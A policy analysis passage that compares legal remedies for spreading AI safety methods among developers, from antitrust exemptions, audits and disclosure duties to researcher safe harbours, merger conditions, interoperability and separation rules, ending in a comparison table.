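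Current law mostly allows companies to exchange safety methods, and guidance could make this easier, so opponents have the better case on that issue. Supporters are more persuasive on agreed delays, because guidance cannot protect those from private lawsuits. Companies that want to make such an agreement need either a statute or an order that binds them all.

The administration has acted on AI since November, but it has not addressed what competitors may agree on. The Justice Department formed a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, led by Woodward and another official, and issued guidance on 3 December, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The guidance covers how prosecutors judge a company's internal controls.

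### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would give outsiders continuing access to a developer's systems. Evaluators who work inside the company can see a model during training, ask staff why they chose a threshold, and check whether the company follows its written safety policy, but they can do little of this if they only get a finished model for a few days.

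The arrangement helps safety methods spread only if confidentiality clauses allow evaluators to apply what they learn to other work. A workable clause might keep a model's design and release date confidential but let evaluators describe testing procedures and common faults without naming the company.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot dismiss them. Evaluators who work inside a developer by invitation may avoid criticising it for fear of losing access. They may also grow sympathetic to colleagues they see every day, which is why bank regulators often rotate their staff. A law could address the fear of losing access by letting the government approve the evaluators and limiting a developer's freedom to replace them.

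There are also too few evaluators to cover many companies. If each developer needed ten evaluators, the four frontier developers would need 40, and the 47 language-model developers the OECD counted would need 470, which is probably more than the few hundred people who do this work full-time. Concentration makes embedded evaluation practical at the frontier, but smaller companies would benefit mainly from what the evaluators published.

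### Compulsory audits

Two federal proposals would make outside review compulsory. One is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Duties would vary with the developer's size, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

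Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and report any imminent serious risk within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure over 50 people.

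Compulsory audits affect which safety methods developers adopt as well as what they disclose. A developer that has to pass a review every year has a reason to adopt whatever procedures reviewers regard as good practice, even if customers don't care about them. If the same few organisations review all the developers, they will probably ask each one similar questions, and a common standard could develop without any agreement between competitors.

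Size thresholds weaken the objection that audits protect large companies. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt. But business customers may come to expect an audit even when the law does not require one, and a small developer would then have to pay for it or lose sales. Anthropic also stands to benefit from rules that suit its existing audits and policies. A set audit fee that rose with revenue would help, as would publishing the audit procedures for free.

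President Trump has rejected the case for strong regulation and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. Audits have some support in both parties. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, named outside auditing as an idea that both large developers and safety advocates favour. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December vote on a combined bill.

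States have moved faster than Congress, and both proposals would limit what states can do. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the FRONTIER Act would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A single rule would spare developers from preparing several versions of the same audit and make the results easier to compare. But if Congress chose a weak rule, states could no longer require a stronger one, and nobody could learn from comparing the states' approaches.

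### The White House Accord

The accord that several large technology companies signed on 29 September has no legal force. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Many companies' safety frameworks lack these governance practices, so the accord mainly affects whether companies adopt them.

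Critics of voluntary commitments can point to broken or weakened promises in companies' safety frameworks, but the White House accord may still have some indirect legal effect. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's December memo cites the accord's terms on internal controls and tells companies to be ready to explain their use of AI to prosecutors. The memo is also addressed to companies that use AI but don't develop it. Prosecutors could therefore come to expect other companies to follow a practice that only a few large companies had a say in. The department could reduce this problem by asking for controls that fit a company's size and risks.

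### Protection for outside researchers

Outside researchers can find weaknesses without being invited, but most developers can close the account of anyone who tests a model's safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections. A developer offering a legal safe harbour promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow the usual rules for reporting a vulnerability, and one offering a technical safe harbour promises not to suspend their accounts for this testing.

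The technical protection matters more to many researchers because losing access can end a project even without a lawsuit. It would also cover the problem that the Copyright Office declined to solve in 2024. More than 100 researchers and others supported the proposal in an open letter soon after its release.

Developers reasonably worry that attackers could pose as researchers. Longpre and his co-authors suggest that universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance, so that developers would not choose their own critics. A fair appeals process could help people whom automatic systems suspend by mistake. Neither measure would stop a developer from acting against someone who published instructions for building a weapon.

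Safe harbours protect researchers who disclose flaws, but a report sent to one developer may not reach others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of co-authors, proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company. The centre would be well suited to jailbreaks, because one that works on a large developer's model often works on others. A researcher who finds a jailbreak affecting 12 companies must now find 12 contacts and follow 12 sets of rules. The centre would replace this with a single report, which the smallest company would receive at the same time as the largest.

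The centre would also hold a list of working attacks, which would make it a target for theft. It could delay publication until companies have had time to respond, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. Small companies would probably gain more from this remedy than from an antitrust exemption, because they would not have to offer anything in exchange.

### Duties to publish

California and the European Union already make some developers disclose their safety practices. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary of incidents without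 naming the companies.

The summary could help smaller developers learn from accidents they would otherwise not hear about. But anonymity is hard to preserve when only a few companies have to report. Readers might identify the developer from the details of an incident, but they might learn little without them.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that supplies a general-purpose model must tell businesses that build on it what the model can and cannot do. This helps a small company using a large developer's model see which protections it still has to add. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

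A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Developers that sign it send a full safety framework and reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office, but publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce serious risks. Most of the information therefore reaches the regulator but not competitors. The AI Office could still help methods spread by publishing the best practices it finds in these reports.

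Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Other critics fear that companies will publish vague text, or that detailed text will help attackers. Regulators could reduce both risks by requiring comparable figures, such as the share of test attacks that a safeguard stopped, while letting companies withhold the attacks themselves.

Publication duties should help most with spreading governance practices, since any company can copy a written rule about who may stop a release. They also turn some promises into obligations. Under California's law, a large developer can be fined for releasing a frontier model without a report, as xAI did with Grok 4 before the law took effect. The duties help much less with spreading methods that depend on private data or experienced staff.

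### Public computing power and shared tests

Some researchers and small developers can read about a method but can't afford the computing power to try it. SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research in California. The U.S. National Science Foundation started a national pilot program in 2024 that gives researchers computing power and other resources, some donated by AI companies.

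The Great American AI Act would create a place where public and private organisations could evaluate AI systems together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. A small company could use shared test equipment and expertise instead of building its own.

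Public computing helps with a company's one-time costs, such as training a classifier or running a large set of tests. It does not help with the cost of running the classifier on every customer's request, unless the government subsidises commercial products. It also does not supply specialists or private data.

Opponents may object that taxpayers would pay for research that profitable companies should fund. Much of the money would also go to Nvidia and the large cloud providers, so the programme could increase concentration in chips and cloud computing while reducing it in research. Governments could reserve some of the capacity for safety work and require users to publish their results, so that the public gets safety research and open findings that private spending often does not provide.

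### Conditions on mergers and partnerships

Antitrust authorities can also approve a merger on the condition that the companies behave in certain ways afterwards. For example, a condition could require Nvidia to prevent its own developers from seeing companies' private models on Hugging Face, and to publish how the site ranks models. This would protect a platform that many developers use to share tests and tools.

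Enforcers can obtain conditions about independence when they settle a merger challenge. In September 2026, twelve states settled their challenge to Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, and the combined company must set up an independent board to monitor editorial independence at CBS News and CNN, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A similar board could monitor the independence of an evaluator or platform after a developer bought it. Critics of the settlement wanted the states to make the company sell some of its businesses.

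Merger conditions don't apply to deals that fall outside merger law. In May 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with Mistral did not qualify for review, because the two companies remained distinct. In *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage*, the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, accuses the authority of giving up and calls for heightened scrutiny of partnerships as well as mergers.

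Stricter review also has a downside for safety. Partnerships with cloud providers funded much of the computing Anthropic uses, and Anthropic has been one of the main sources of published safety methods. An authority could allow a cloud provider to invest in a developer under certain conditions, such as a ban on passing on what it learns about the developer's operations.

### Interoperability and what US courts will order

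An interoperability rule requires a company to make its products work with its competitors' products. In AI, such a rule could require large cloud platforms to let customers attach any company's safety filter to any model, or to export test records in a common format. A small company with a good filter could then sell it to a large developer's customers, and a buyer could change models without rebuilding its safeguards.

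The latest Google decision suggests that US courts are willing to order this sort of remedy. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised markets for advertising technology. On 2 September 2026 she ordered Google to connect its tools to Prebid, an open-source standard for online auctions, and to let publishers export their own data. She also barred Google's ad-buying system from favouring the company's other tools, and appointed a monitor and a technical committee for six years. She refused the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its advertising exchange.

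A separate case about Google's search engine had a similar result in September 2025. The judge ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search data and barred exclusive deals to distribute products including its Gemini app, but did not break up the company. Both sides have appealed. The decision shows that a court can make a dominant company give competitors access to data. Followers often lack this kind of access with safety methods.

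But these courts acted only after finding that Google had broken the law. No court has made such a finding about a developer's AI models, and several companies compete at the frontier. The advertising case also took more than three and a half years from the government's complaint to the remedy, long enough for a developer that releases a model every four months to release about ten.

### Separation and non-discrimination

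Legislators could instead set rules before anyone breaks the law. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that parts of the AI industry are stable enough to regulate now, and that such rules are likely to work better than antitrust suits afterwards. They draw on the law of railways, telephone networks and other industries in which companies depend on a few suppliers. A separation rule would stop a supplier of an essential input from competing with its own customers, and a non-discrimination rule would require it to serve them all on equal terms.

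Separation might require a cloud provider to give up its own AI models. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* would also consider keeping model developers out of related markets and stopping chip designers from investing in those developers. A cloud provider with no models of its own would have less reason to favour one developer or study another's operations. Smaller developers could then get computing power on fairer terms, leaving them more money for safety work.

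ICLE opposes intervention of this kind, arguing in *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* that the market has not tipped towards the old technology giants, since OpenAI leads among consumers and Anthropic appears to lead in sales to businesses. Narechania and Sitaraman can reply that new model developers still depend on a few suppliers in the much more concentrated markets for chips and cloud computing. They also doubt that open-source development can fully replace other forms of competition.

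ICLE's objection is stronger for models than for chips and clouds. But even a successful separation would not require anyone to disclose a safety method. It might also reduce the profits that could pay for safety research and increase the number of frontier developers, which adds risk in most of the race models. Supporters of separation therefore need other reasons for it, such as lowering prices or reducing large companies' political power.

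Non-discrimination rules are more closely linked to safety. A rule could require a developer to offer companies that build on its model the same classifiers it uses in its own product, at the same price for everyone. This would affect both access and adoption, because a small company could switch on a tested safeguard without building one. The developer could object that its safeguards don't suit every use, so the rule should require it to offer them but let customers choose others.

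### The remedies compared

The last column of the table rates how far each remedy could strengthen the companies that already lead the market.

| Remedy | Step it acts on | Main beneficiaries | Risk of entrenching incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for exchanging safety information | Disclosure and access, among participants | Companies with something to trade | Medium, because nobody has to admit outsiders |
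| Exemption for agreed delays | Adoption, by giving companies more time | The public, if the danger is real; leading developers | High, because notices are secret and delays have no time limit |
| Agency guidance and business review letters | Disclosure and access | Companies that want to share but fear a government suit | Low if outsiders can join on equal terms |
| Embedded evaluators | Disclosure, first to evaluators | The developers reviewed; others if contracts let lessons travel | Low |
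| Compulsory audits | Disclosure and adoption | Customers, the public and audit organisations | Medium, lower with size thresholds |
| White House Accord | Adoption | Companies that help to set its standards | Medium |
| Protection for outside researchers | Disclosure | Universities and small developers | Very low |
| Publication duties | Disclosure, and adoption of governance practices | Followers and outside researchers | Low with size thresholds |
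| Public computing and shared tests | Access and adoption | Universities and small developers | Low for model developers, higher for chip and cloud suppliers |
| Merger conditions | Access to shared platforms and evaluators | Competitors that depend on them | Reduces entrenchment if enforced |
| Interoperability | Access and adoption | Business customers and makers of safety tools | Reduces entrenchment |
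| Separation | Access to computing power | Small developers | Reduces entrenchment, but could cut funding for safety research |
| Non-discrimination | Access and adoption | Companies that build on others' models | Low, though customers may depend more on large developers' safeguards |
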